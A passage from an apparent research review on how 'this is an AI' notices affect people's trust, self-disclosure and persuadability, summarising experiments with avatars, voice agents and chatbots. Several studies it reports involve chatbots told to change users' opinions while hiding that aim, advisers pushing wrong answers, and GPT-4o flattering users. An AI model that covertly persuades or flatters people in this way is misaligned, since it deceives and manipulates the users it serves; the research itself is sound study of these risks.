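| Notice effect | −0.17 | +0.16 | −0.16 | +0.19 |

Benadof and colleagues compared each avatar with the real woman. The labelled photorealistic avatar did not significantly change people's intention to follow the instructions (−0.16), but it made them less willing to return (−0.31). They conclude that the label reduces some patients' loyalty to the dentist without affecting compliance.

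But the labelled avatar differs from the real woman in both its face and its notice. The photorealistic avatar lowered willingness to return by 0.15 even without a notice, so only about half of the 0.31 drop is due to the notice. The notice's effect, −0.16 points, has a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to +0.1, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the notice put anyone off. The two notice effects in the photorealistic columns are almost identical.

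The notice lowered ratings of the photorealistic avatar and raised ratings of the cartoon. The interaction is about −0.33 for following the instructions and −0.35 for returning, each about twice its standard error, so both are on the edge of statistical significance. This pattern is the opposite of what De Cicco and colleagues found with their food-ordering chatbot, where friendlier language cancelled the notice's negative effect. Expectancy violation theory does predict it, since a face that passes for human raises expectations that the notice then violates. The notice may have helped the cartoon by explaining an otherwise odd choice of presenter, but participants weren't asked about this.

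All of these effects are small. Almost everyone intended to follow the instructions, so the ratings had little room to rise. People understood the video equally well in every group. In a follow-up with photorealistic avatars, women's intention to follow the instructions was 0.32 points higher with a male avatar than with a female one, nearly twice the effect of the notice.

Willingness to return also measures trust in the dentist more than trust in the avatar. A patient might follow every instruction and still resent a dentist who left the explanation to a machine. The notice in De Cicco and colleagues' study likewise lowered trust in the firm. A notice may therefore damage a company's reputation even when customers believe what the labelled speaker tells them.

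### Avatars in the role of clinician

Two other medical experiments compared a labelled AI with a human but did not include an unlabelled version of the AI, so they can't show the effect of a notice. They do show how much ratings and intentions can differ.

In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, Sartore and Signori showed 338 women aged 40 to 80 a message recommending either a mammogram or psychotherapy. The message came from a named human clinician or from a lifelike avatar of the same woman, introduced as an AI assistant. The women rated the human as more trustworthy (5.73 against 5.08 on a seven-point scale) and slightly more accurate, but they were about as willing to act on the avatar's advice as on the human's (average intentions of 4.82 and 4.72).

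Sartore and Signori suggest that when a message concerns something as serious as an undetected cancer, people attend to what it says and care less about who says it. They conclude that a health service has no reason to hide its use of AI. Their explanation is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they had no message about something trivial for comparison.

Their average also combines two topics with different results. The interaction they report implies that the avatar's score relative to the human's was about 0.7 points higher on one topic than on the other. The avatar therefore probably did somewhat better than the human on one topic and somewhat worse on the other, but the paper does not report which. The eeriness finding also needs checking, because the text reports that the women found the avatar eerier, while the table shows a higher eeriness score for the human.

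In 2022, Mayer, Swysen and colleagues had 163 healthy volunteers in Heidelberg act out a consultation in which a physician told them that they had the gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder (*Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations*). Some met the physician in person and some by video call. Others used a text chatbot or a talking avatar that they believed was an AI physician, but a researcher was secretly choosing its lines from a script.

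People reported less stress with the supposed AI (an average of 52.1) than with a human (63.5). They may have felt less judged by a machine. They may also have taken the scene less seriously, since people who found the situation more believable generally also found it more stressful. The avatar consultation scored lowest for believability (31.9, against 45 to 48 for the other three), although the differences were not statistically significant.

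That score measures how convincing the role-play felt, not whether people believed the speaker. The memory test is more informative. People who had talked to the avatar answered 94% of multiple-choice questions about the consultation correctly, compared with 93% after a meeting in person and 86% after the text chat. At least in this setting, people took in what the speaker said even when they thought it was an AI.

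### Humanlike design when everyone knows

The medical studies don't settle whether people trust a labelled AI more when it seems more human. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had people chat by text with a chatbot and then play a money game with it. They varied the chatbot's presentation, including its name, emojis, informal language and reply speed, and its sociability, meaning its warmth, empathy and interest in the user. On average, people did not entrust more points to a chatbot that seemed more human. This was true even of the version that combined both changes, although people wrote more messages to it.

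People in Brazil said they trusted the humanlike chatbot more. In Japan, however, the version with a humanlike presentation but a matter-of-fact manner lowered reported trust and made people less keen to use the chatbot again. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice when humanlike behaviour is faked because they are familiar with humanlike machines.

These national differences are tentative. Each version had about 100 users per country, enough to detect only fairly large effects. There were also 108 comparisons, covering six outcomes for three versions in six countries. Even if humanlike design had no effect, about five of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The average across countries is much more certain, but it comes from short chats about everyday topics such as food, and a voice or a face might have had a larger effect.

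One explanation for the null result is that the humanlike versions did not seem more competent or intelligent. People may like a machine that seems warm and friendly but still base their decisions on how capable they think it is.

*What's the Difference?* (2026), the experiment on diagnosing symptoms, supports the same conclusion for a spoken AI. Its 81 participants made 648 diagnoses, each time choosing from three options before hearing an AI's recommendation. The AI spoke in either an expressive voice, with audible breaths and the German hesitation "ähm", or a flat, low one. Listeners rated the expressive voice as warmer, more natural and more trustworthy, but no more competent.

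People changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them, with no significant difference between the voices, and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Their confidence rose by about one point on a seven-point scale when the AI agreed and barely fell when it disagreed. The confidence estimates are precise enough to make a large difference between the voices unlikely, but the estimates for changes of diagnosis are too imprecise to do the same, because so few people changed theirs after the AI agreed with them.

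Listeners also rated both voices as fairly artificial. A voice that passes for a person might be more persuasive, though the ratings give little reason to expect it to seem more expert.

### Rejecting wrong advice

None of the experiments so far can measure how well calibrated people's trust is. The partner in the investment game never broke a promise, the dental instructions were sound, and the diagnosis experiment had no designated correct answer. A notice might have made participants better or worse at telling good advice from bad, and the results would have looked the same.

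The most useful figures come from text chat. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then had an AI adviser argue for an answer to five of them. On the first four, the adviser was always right, always wrong or right half the time, depending on the group. The researchers then looked at the fifth, where the adviser always disagreed with the person's first answer.

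When people did not learn the correct answers along the way, the adviser's record made almost no difference to whether they took its advice. On questions where they had little confidence in their first answer, people switched to the adviser's fifth answer 89% of the time if its first four answers had all been wrong, and 90% of the time if they had all been right.

In a later experiment with 420 students, Jones and colleagues chose a fifth question that each student had answered correctly and confidently, so the adviser's advice on it was always wrong. Among students who got no feedback, 48% gave up their right answer when the adviser had been wrong on every earlier question, and 38% did when it had been right on every one, a difference that could be due to chance. Among students who saw the correct answer after each conversation, only 21% gave up their right answer when the adviser had been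 wrong on every earlier question.

However, feedback also made the good adviser's one mistake more dangerous, because students had reasonably learned that it was reliable. Among those who had seen it proved right four times, 67% let it talk them out of a correct answer. Knowing how far to trust a system in general is a different skill from spotting which of its answers is wrong, and a notice that says "this is an AI" helps at most with the first.

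In three of their four experiments, Jones and colleagues also varied whether the adviser argued for a right or wrong answer. Their figures give the two shares in the formula, where following the advice means switching to the adviser's answer.

| Adviser and question | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, fifth question, people unsure of their answer | 76% | 82% | −6 |
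| AI, first question, people sure of their answer | 84% | 57% | +27 |
| AI, fifth question, people sure of their answer | 78% | 63% | +15 |
| Human, fifth question, people sure of their answer | 65% | 33% | +32 |

The −6 is not distinguishable from zero. When people had no firm view of their own, they followed right and wrong advice about equally often, presumably because they had nothing to check it against. They did better on questions they felt sure about.

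The last two rows come from the same experiment, with GPT-5 as the AI. People followed the AI more often than they followed other participants, whether it was right or wrong. Their score was about half as high with the AI, though that gap could be chance. A person who has to defend a false answer tends to do it badly, especially if they don't believe it, and listeners lose that clue when an AI argues for any answer with equal fluency.

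Jones and colleagues did not vary whether people got an AI notice. They described the adviser only as "an advisor", but in the GPT-5 experiment 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it as one, probably because it wrote long messages quickly. These people knew roughly what a notice would have told them, and still followed its wrong advice 63% of the time. Of the nine people who took the AI for a human, eight switched to its answer, compared with 69% of the others, but nine people are too few to show whether recognising an AI makes people more careful.

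Participants in the first two experiments had also read a general caution that "the advisor may not always be correct." Everyone read it, so its effect is unknown, but it did not stop people from deferring to an adviser that was always wrong. People in the group without feedback rated that adviser as wrong more often than the good one, so they followed it despite having some sense that it was unreliable.

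A label can help people reject bad content if it appears only on bad content. In an experiment described in Toronto Metropolitan University's *Designing safeguards against deepfake deception in the digital age*, a clear on-screen statement that a video was a deepfake lowered viewers' trust in it, though a small share of the students who took part still trusted the videos enough to follow the requests in them. People who heed a "deepfake" label reject the right videos because genuine ones don't carry it, but an AI notice appears on a system's good and bad answers alike.

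None of these studies tests whether a notice makes people better at rejecting wrong advice. They therefore don't directly support the European Commission's prediction that knowing they are talking to an AI "will help" people calibrate their trust, whether the AI uses text or a voice and face. The prediction could still be true if a notice prompts people to check the answers. But a notice could also make people worse at rejecting wrong advice, because people in Jones and colleagues' experiments deferred to an AI more than to a person on factual questions.

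In a simple experiment, a voice agent would give each person one piece of advice, which would be right for half of them and wrong for the other half. A random half of each group would also hear a notice that they were talking to an AI. The effect of the notice would be the difference in calibrated-trust scores between people who heard it and people who did not.

Each score is already a difference between two shares, so the estimate is noisy. If about half the people in each of the four groups follow the advice, the standard error is about 1/√n, with n people per group. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement requires a standard error of about 3.6 points, or about 780 people per group and 3,100 in all. Giving each person several pieces of advice would reduce that number, as long as nobody learned the correct answers in between. Otherwise the experiment would measure the effect of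 feedback, which most callers never get.

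## What people reveal to a voice or face they know is an AI

People can doubt an AI's advice and still tell it a great deal about themselves. Suppose a health insurer's phone agent asks a caller how much they drink. If the agent has just said it is an AI, the caller might hold back because they don't know where the recording will go, or because they see no point in confiding in something that can't sympathise. They might also answer more frankly than they would to a person, because a machine won't think less of them. Researchers have found evidence that an AI notice can have either effect.

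### Relief from being judged

People admitted more to computers long before computers could hold a conversation. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) review studies in which people revealed more on computer forms than in traditional assessments, especially about illegal or stigmatised matters. They think people become guarded when someone else is in the room and when they believe someone is judging each answer as they give it. Some survey interviewers have removed the live judgement by asking a question and having the respondent write the answer on a separate sheet and seal it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though the interviewer is still in the room and they know that someone will read the sheet later.

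Gratch and colleagues then tested the effect of merely believing that one is talking to an AI. They recruited 239 people through Craigslist to talk with a virtual woman on a screen. She asked where they came from, then about symptoms such as poor sleep, and finally what they were most proud of. She nodded, asked follow-up questions and said she was sorry to hear bad news. Beforehand, the researchers told some people that she used artificial intelligence to hold the conversation. They told the others that she was "like a puppet" operated by a colleague who would watch and listen from another room. In both groups, a human chose her lines in some sessions and software chose them in others.

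People who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged than those who thought a human was in control (an average score of 16.5 against 18.6). They also scored lower (56.3 against 59.8) on a questionnaire that indirectly measures how far people present themselves as better than they are. The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic and standard errors correspond to about 0.4. Whether a human or software was really choosing the character's lines made no difference to either score.

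Von der Pütten and colleagues' null result doesn't really conflict with this, because their experiment was so small that it would miss an effect of 0.4 standard deviations more than half the time.

Gratch and colleagues analysed only 154 of their 239 participants. They dropped 21 because the human operator had found out which description the person had heard. Most of the other 64 seem to have given the wrong answer when asked whether a computer or a human had controlled the figure, so about a quarter of the participants did not believe or did not take in what they had heard, even though the researchers had explained it with pictures. Dropping them also weakens the random assignment, since people who doubt the description may differ from those who accept it.

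The comparison also differs from the one a notice creates. Callers who get no notice aren't told that a stranger is watching them from another room, which is more unsettling than an ordinary conversation with a clerk. One participant complained about the people listening in: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Some of the difference may therefore come from discomfort at a hidden observer, which a notice on an ordinary phone call would not relieve.

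These scores show only that people felt freer to talk. A companion article in *Computers in Human Behavior*, led by Gale Lucas, covers what they said. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, people spoke more openly and honestly when they believed they were talking only to a computer. The two papers share authors, so the companion article is not independent confirmation.

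### Soldiers and a virtual interviewer

Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, tested a virtual interviewer with 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. The service members answered three questions about post-traumatic stress, such as whether they had nightmares about a horrible experience. They did so on the official form that goes into their military health record, on an anonymous computer form, and in a spoken conversation with the virtual interviewer. They reported more symptoms in the conversation than on either form. In a second, larger study, the difference only approached significance.

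After technical failures, 24 people remained in the first study. All of them filled in the anonymous form before the interview, and the interviewer worded the questions slightly differently and could ask for more detail. They may have remembered more simply because the interview got them talking.

The researchers also promised that nobody would watch the interview and that the recordings would stay within the team. Such promises matter to service members. In earlier research that Lucas and colleagues describe, those who answered anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the official forms showed. Commercial AI notices rarely come with such promises, so they may bring much less relief.

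Socially anxious people probably feel the relief more than others. In *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, Kang and Gratch compared interviews with virtual humans to interviews with real people on video. Socially anxious people revealed more about themselves to the virtual humans, while less anxious people did not.

### When the computer goes first

When someone tells them something personal, people usually share something personal in return. Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, found that this also happens with computers. Consumers were more likely to reveal something intimate if the computer first shared information about itself, and if its questions began with mild topics and gradually became more personal. For instance, a computer might mention that people rarely use its full power and then ask about the user's own disappointments. In a second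 experiment, Moon found that such an exchange could affect how consumers behaved in later interactions.

In 2018, Ho, Hancock and Miner examined whether confiding in a machine does people any good. Their 98 participants typed to a partner on an online chat platform. *Replika in the Metaverse*, an article about the companion chatbot Replika, reports that people who confided in what they took to be a chatbot benefited as much, emotionally and psychologically, as those who confided in a person. The benefit came from talking about feelings and not just facts.

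Later researchers have applied Moon's idea to newer chatbots and to virtual counsellors with faces, with mixed results. *When AI chatbots understand emotions* describes an experiment in which users trusted a chatbot more, and were more willing to open up, after it revealed personal information. But the review in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* also covers a chatbot whose deep self-disclosure created no intimacy. Perhaps people are put off when a machine describes sorrows it could not plausibly have lived through.

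Moon's consumers knew they were using a computer, so none of this depends on deceiving people about what they are talking to. A company could therefore script a labelled voice agent to reveal something personal about itself before each personal question. Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't forbid that, as long as people still understand that they are talking to an AI.

### Patients who hold back

*Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence against the idea that people open up to machines. Its 373 participants imagined a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" One group imagined talking to a doctor in person. Another saw a screenshot of a typed chat with "Dr. Johnny Doe", and another saw the same chat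 with "MindGuideBot", which was labelled as an AI. The table gives average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more of the quality rated.

| | Doctor in person | Doctor by chat | Labelled chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to reveal private information | 4.78 | 4.23 | 3.85 |
| Felt less constrained and less judged | 4.76 | 4.52 | 4.44 |
| Thought the partner was a machine | 3.10 | 5.12 | 5.92 |

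People were least willing to confide in the chatbot, and they didn't feel any freer with it. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that patients think an AI can't be accountable for what it does with a secret, and that in health care this outweighs any relief from judgement.

However, more than half of the gap comes from moving the doctor from the room to a chat window, which lowered willingness by 0.55 points. Replacing the doctor with a chatbot lowered it by another 0.37 points, with a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.83, so the label may have had no effect.

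The bottom row of the table makes that step even harder to interpret. People who saw the chat with the doctor mostly agreed that they had been talking to a "machine-based agent". They may have thought the phrase covered any conversation on a phone, or suspected that Dr. Doe was a bot. Either way, the two chat groups' beliefs differed less than the design intended.

Participants also only imagined the consultation, and Zhou and colleagues found that people judge machines much more harshly in imagined conversations than in real ones. The screenshots had no voice or moving face. The experiment still gives reason to doubt that patients would welcome a machine, but it provides little evidence about how someone would answer a warm voice waiting for a reply.

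### People who say they confide because it isn't human

One survey suggests the opposite. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Shibuya, 2026) analysed the answers of 2,400 people in Japan to questions about generative AI. One question asked whether they had consulted an AI about matters they couldn't tell other people. Another listed, among possible reasons for using AI, not having to worry what it thinks because it isn't human.

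Shibuya's figures imply that 45% of those who chose this reason had brought such a secret to an AI, compared with 10% of everyone else. The share was highest, at 52.5%, among people who also felt that the AI reasoned like them.

The survey can't show that thinking of AI as non-human caused people to confide in it. Someone who has told a chatbot a secret will naturally look for a reason afterwards, and "it won't judge me" is a good one. Only 152 of the 2,400 respondents chose that reason, including 69 of the 289 who had confided in an AI, so about three-quarters of those who had confided didn't give it. A law that makes people more aware that they're talking to a machine might therefore matter a lot to a small group and hardly at all to the rest.

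This would also help explain why Zhou and colleagues found no average difference in self-disclosure. Suppose people reveal five personal details on average, with a standard deviation of two. A notice then leads half of them to reveal two more and the other half two fewer, regardless of how open they were to begin with. The average stays at five, but the standard deviation rises to about 2.8 (√(4 + 4)). Researchers comparing only the averages would conclude that the notice had no effect, although it had changed how much everyone revealed.

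### Job interviews with an AI that introduces itself

In all of these studies, people had little to lose by talking. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied real job interviews, where every answer could affect an applicant's chances. They worked with a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent called Anna AI, or a choice between the two. Anna AI began by telling applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision.

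All the AI interviews included the notice, so the experiment can't show what difference it made, only how people behaved after hearing it. About 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI. Even so, the AI interviews covered an average of 6.8 out of 14 possible topics, compared with 5.5 in the human interviews. Recruiters offered jobs to 9.7% of applicants in the AI group and 8.7% in the human group.

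The extra topics are weak evidence that applicants were more candid. Jabarian and Henkel counted a topic if the interviewer raised it and the applicant replied with at least three meaningful words, so the count depends heavily on how thorough the interviewer was. Human recruiters also ended interviews early much more often than the AI did, for instance when an applicant lived too far away. As with the truck drivers, applicants may have revealed more simply because the conversation was longer. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the AI's results to interviews that were more structured and consistent but still adapted to each applicant.

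Applicants' own ratings support that explanation. They found the AI less natural to talk to than a human, but no less stressful and no more comfortable. We should expect this if the relief comes from believing that nobody is judging. The applicants knew that a recruiter would review the interview later and decide whether to hire them, so they had as much reason to impress as they would have had face to face. The sealed envelope reassures a survey respondent because whoever opens it can't make that kind of decision about them.

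Some other results suggest that some people are relieved to talk to a machine. Among applicants who had the choice, 78% picked the AI, and they had slightly lower scores on the language and reasoning tests than those who picked a human. People who are unsure of themselves may prefer to make mistakes in front of a machine. In a survey, 3.3% of applicants in the AI group said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% in the human group. But the AI could also interview people whenever they liked, even straight after the invitation, and Jabarian and Henkel think this convenience may be the main reason applicants chose it.

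### What the sound of a voice gives away

Much of the evidence on confiding in machines comes from typed conversations, which differ from spoken ones in several ways. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, a review of chatbots and mental health, draws on the psychologist John Suler's account, in which people are less inhibited online because they feel anonymous, can't be seen, and don't have to deal with a reaction in real time. On the phone with an AI, people still can't be seen, but they are expected to answer within a second or two. On a video call, they may also be on camera.

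Bonezzi, Melzner and Meyvis conclude in *Do We Reveal More or Less About Ourselves*, a summary of their *Journal of Marketing* article, that people may choose to tell a device more or less when they speak than when they type, depending on the circumstances. Both seem plausible. Speech is quick and hard to take back, so people may blurt out things they would have deleted from a message. But someone on a bus may not want to say the name of their medication aloud.

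A face may make people more guarded. *From robots to chatbots*, a review of research on human-AI interaction, reports that users revealed less to a counselling chatbot when its interface had a visual cue, especially if the chatbot's personality was introverted. Gratch and colleagues mention a study in which patients tried harder to look good the longer they dealt with a virtual human, while patients using a text system tried less over time. If a face makes people feel they have an audience again, being told they are talking to an AI may put them less at ease with a video avatar than with a voice on the phone.

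Speaking also reveals information that people never chose to share. According to Bonezzi and colleagues, the sound of a voice and the noises around it can reveal a person's emotions, health, ethnicity, personality, identity and current activity. For example, a caller who decides not to mention an illness may cough, and one who says everything is fine may have a trembling voice or a baby crying in the background. The researchers advise marketers on using such signals to target customers, and call on policymakers to better protect the privacy of people who talk to devices.

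An AI notice can do very little to stop callers revealing things through the sound of their voice. It might lead them to choose their words more carefully, but they can't choose how they sound in the same way, and the only sure way to withhold their voice is to hang up. Article 50(3) of the AI Act requires organisations to tell people when they use a system to recognise emotions from signals such as voice, but that is a separate notice. A caller who has heard only "I am an AI assistant" has no reason to think that anything is analysing how they sound.

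### When a truthful notice leads people to reveal more

The European Commission's three purposes for the notice all concern what people take from the system, not what they reveal to it. The reasoning does not account for the possibility that knowing they are talking to a machine might make people less careful with their own secrets.

Suppose the insurer's caller would tell a human clerk that they have two drinks a week, but truthfully tells the AI that they have ten. If the answer goes to a doctor, they may get better care. If it goes to the department that sets their premium, they pay more because of the notice. They were right to believe they were talking to an AI, but wrong to infer that no person would learn the answer. Some of Gratch and colleagues' participants made the same mistake. They believed they were alone with a computer and were less afraid of being judged, while a human operator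 was listening and choosing the figure's next line.

We don't know how often this would happen with real notices. People seem most likely to feel this relief when the subject is embarrassing, they would otherwise have thought they were talking to a human, and they don't expect anyone to use their answers against them. Job applicants have reason to expect that their answers could be used against them, which may be why they felt no more at ease with Anna AI. The patients in Alsaad and colleagues' study had an embarrassing subject to discuss, but they also needed help and may have thought only a human doctor could give it.

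The effect would also be smaller than in Gratch and colleagues' laboratory study, where everyone in the analysis believed the description they had heard. If only about half of callers learn something new from a notice, as might happen with Tavus' Griffin, an effect of 0.4 standard deviations on those people becomes an average of 0.2 across all callers. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, making each group more than twice the size of the entire sample Gratch and colleagues analysed.

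That experiment would use an agent that people often mistake for a human, withhold the notice from a random group, and measure how much people reveal about a sensitive subject. Another group could hear the notice and also be told that staff may listen to the recording. If people open up because they think nobody is listening, this warning should make them as guarded as the group that heard no notice.

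## Persuasion by an agent that people know is an AI

Someone who talks freely to an agent also gives it a chance to change their mind. Suppose the insurer's phone agent tells the caller that it is an AI, asks its questions about drinking, and then argues for a more expensive policy. Whether the disclosure helps the caller resist depends on what makes people resist persuasion.

### Recognising an attempt to persuade

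In 1994 Friestad and Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, which holds that people learn over the years how others try to influence them, and that they resist when they recognise such an attempt. If a neighbour praises a car, most people take it as an opinion. If a salesman on commission praises it in the same words, they wonder what he has left out, because they know he is trying to sell it.

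An AI notice doesn't tell people the system's purpose. "This is an AI" is as true of a system that reads out train times as of one that a campaign has set up to win votes. An intent notice states the purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who built their UK trial around this distinction, add a condition from research on sponsored posts, that revealing the intent matters only if people hadn't already worked it out. The model therefore predicts that an AI notice will do little against persuasion by itself, unless people have come to associate AI callers with selling.

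### One chatbot and three groups

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their study with 1,500 participants in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. Each participant discussed one of 60 policies with the same chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It had instructions to persuade them with facts, studies and expert opinion, and not to reveal that this was its goal. The chatbot's server never received information on which notice a person had seen, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to it.

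The policies and instructions came from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 people in the UK chatted with 19 language models across three experiments. Of the eight strategies tested, supplying information worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked policies on which those chatbots had been unusually persuasive, so their results probably overstate what a chatbot would achieve on an average issue. But a larger effect also leaves more room for a notice to reduce it.

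One group got no notice, a second got the AI notice, and a third got the AI notice plus an intent notice. In a highlighted box, the third group read that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", which position it would defend, and that it had been told not to admit this during the chat. The card also quoted the instructions.

| | No notice | AI notice | AI notice and intent notice |
|---|---|---|---|
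| Movement towards the policy (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that their partner was an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Awareness of being persuaded (1–7, adjusted) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's equivalence tests ruled out all but small effects of the AI notice on people's opinions, how warmly they felt towards the chatbot, and how manipulative they found it. Nearly everyone who got the notice remembered it, but 29.5% of the group without a notice also remembered seeing one, which suggests it was obvious to them that the chatbot was an AI.

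The intent notice cut the chatbot's influence by about 6.8 points compared with the AI notice alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect was negative for all 60 policies. Only 79.1% of people remembered the part about intent. Dividing the average effect by the share of people the notice informed gives a reduction of about 8.6 points among those people.

These people also behaved much as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. They reported looking harder for flaws in the arguments, and they were twice as likely to write something like "not convinced". They weren't significantly angrier, but they thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties for it. The AI notice had no such effect. A campaign that must reveal its intent may therefore lose goodwill as well as influence, which gives it a reason to describe that intent as vaguely as the law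 allows.

### What the intent notice did and didn't do

People who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved 6.3 points towards its position. This doesn't necessarily mean the disclosure failed, because some of the chatbot's facts were presumably both new and true, and a lawyer's argument can be good even when everyone knows who is paying the lawyer.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told GPT-4o to persuade with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under their other strategies. Ideally, a notice that the chatbot intends to persuade would lead people to discount the false claims and keep the true ones, which would be calibrated trust. But if a notice halved the chatbot's influence, people might instead have discounted every claim by half.

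It's also unclear which part of the notice caused the effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their notice combined the aim, the method and the order to conceal the aim. The last of these is close to an accusation of deceit, and a notice that only said "this assistant promotes policy X" might have had a smaller effect. People who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may also not like to admit that it succeeded, so part of the 6.8 points could be a change in what they reported, not in what they believed. The extra disagreement in the chats suggests that the resistance was at least partly real.

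Revealing the chatbot's intent halved the effect even though many people already suspected that it was trying to influence them. Without any notice, people scored 4.6 on the awareness scale, above its midpoint of 4. The result also complicates the idea that revealing intent helps only when people don't already know it.

Finally, participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages before they could move on. Those who got the intent notice wrote slightly more messages than those with no notice (3.4 versus 3.0), so they weren't cutting the chat short. On a real phone line, some would have hung up, as the truck drivers did, before the agent could persuade them.

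### What a text notice can't test

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two other studies with similar results. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written persuasive messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that a language model was about equally effective at arguing people out of conspiracy beliefs whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a human.

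These two studies say more about humanlike agents than the UK trial's AI notice does. To see why, it helps to split the effect of a notice into two factors:

notice effect ≈ share of people whose belief it corrects × effect of that belief on persuasion

In the UK trial the first factor was only about 1%, so the trial can't tell us whether believing that a partner is human makes people easier to persuade. (The formula leaves out the reminding effect that De Cicco and colleagues found, but the UK trial gives no sign of one.)

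In Boissin and colleagues' comparison, the second factor seems to be near zero for typed conversations about conspiracy beliefs. If it is also near zero for voices and faces, a notice will do almost nothing to reduce persuasion, even when it corrects every listener. Readers in Gallegos and colleagues' study probably learned something from the label, since a page of text gives few clues about who wrote it. But a written message persuades less than a conversation, so the label had less influence to remove. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and chatting with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

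The second factor might differ in speech because typed AI persuasion seems to work largely by supplying facts. Across the strategies Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation under the information strategy. A fact is equally true whether a person or a machine reports it, so the speaker's identity should matter little in text.

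Speech can't convey as many facts as text, because listeners can't skim or reread. If it persuades anyway, part of the effect probably comes from rapport, tone or a sense of obligation, which seem more likely to depend on whether the speaker is human. The debtors who broke their promises to an AI caller are consistent with this, although that AI was also worse at conversation than the human callers.

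### Ten minutes of talk about feminism

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Either side could interrupt. Before asking for consent, the researchers told participants that they would be talking to a voice AI. Participants rated their opinion from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far") before and after the conversation.

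One group talked to an AI instructed to argue that feminism has not gone far enough, another to an AI instructed to argue that it has gone too far, and a third to an AI with no assigned position. The control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI, so any shift that comes merely from thinking aloud appears there too.

Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI that argued "not far enough" moved 0.96 points in that direction, and people who talked to the one that argued "too far" moved 0.38 points the other way. On a 100-point scale these would be about 10 and 4 points. So a voice can change opinions on a contested subject even when people know it's an AI. We can't tell from this experiment whether the notice had any effect, because everyone got it, or whether the voice persuaded more than text would have, because nobody typed.

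The AI with no assigned position also moved people, by 0.37 points towards "not far enough". A provider required to disclose what it had set the system up to achieve could truthfully have said that it had set no position, and the conversations would still have pushed opinions in one direction. An intent notice therefore cannot reveal a slant that nobody intended.

Frantzi and colleagues also found that people were poor judges of how much the AI had persuaded them. They rated the three versions as about equally persuasive, although the versions had changed their opinions by quite different amounts. An AI model coded the transcripts and classified GPT-4o as flattering the speaker or avoiding confrontation in 87 to 98% of conversations. When it did this, people found it more persuasive and more in agreement with them, but their opinions did not change more than in other conversations.

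This fits poorly with the persuasion knowledge model, which relies on people noticing an attempt to persuade them. People have little to notice when an agent warmly agrees with them while arguing the other side. However, the study found only a correlation between flattery and people's impressions, and it covered one model, since retired, and one topic.

### A small test of spoken arguments

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues had GPT-5 argue aloud with 24 Americans over propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid." Participants replied aloud and could see a transcript. Their opinions moved significantly further toward the position the AI argued for than those of nine people who had discussed an unrelated topic (p = 0.002).

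It isn't clear whether these 24 people knew they were talking to an AI. Moore and colleagues write in an appendix that they told participants to expect a persuasive dialogue with an AI. If so, people changed their minds despite having both an AI notice and, in effect, an intent notice. But the researchers write in their ethics statement that they revealed the AI after the experiment, and their general on-screen instructions refer to "another participant". The result can't be evidence for or against notices until someone establishes which account is right. It also can't show whether speech persuades better than text, because the groups were tiny and the researchers recruited them at different times.

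Moore and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message in a typed conversation, and 84 people's answers fell into two patterns. Just over half moved by only about 4 points out of 100 on average. The rest moved by about 44, mostly early in the chat, and then drifted partly back. If spoken conversations are similar, a notice that comes a few minutes in will reach the most persuadable people after most of the persuasion has happened.

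### A whale, two celebrities and a stranger

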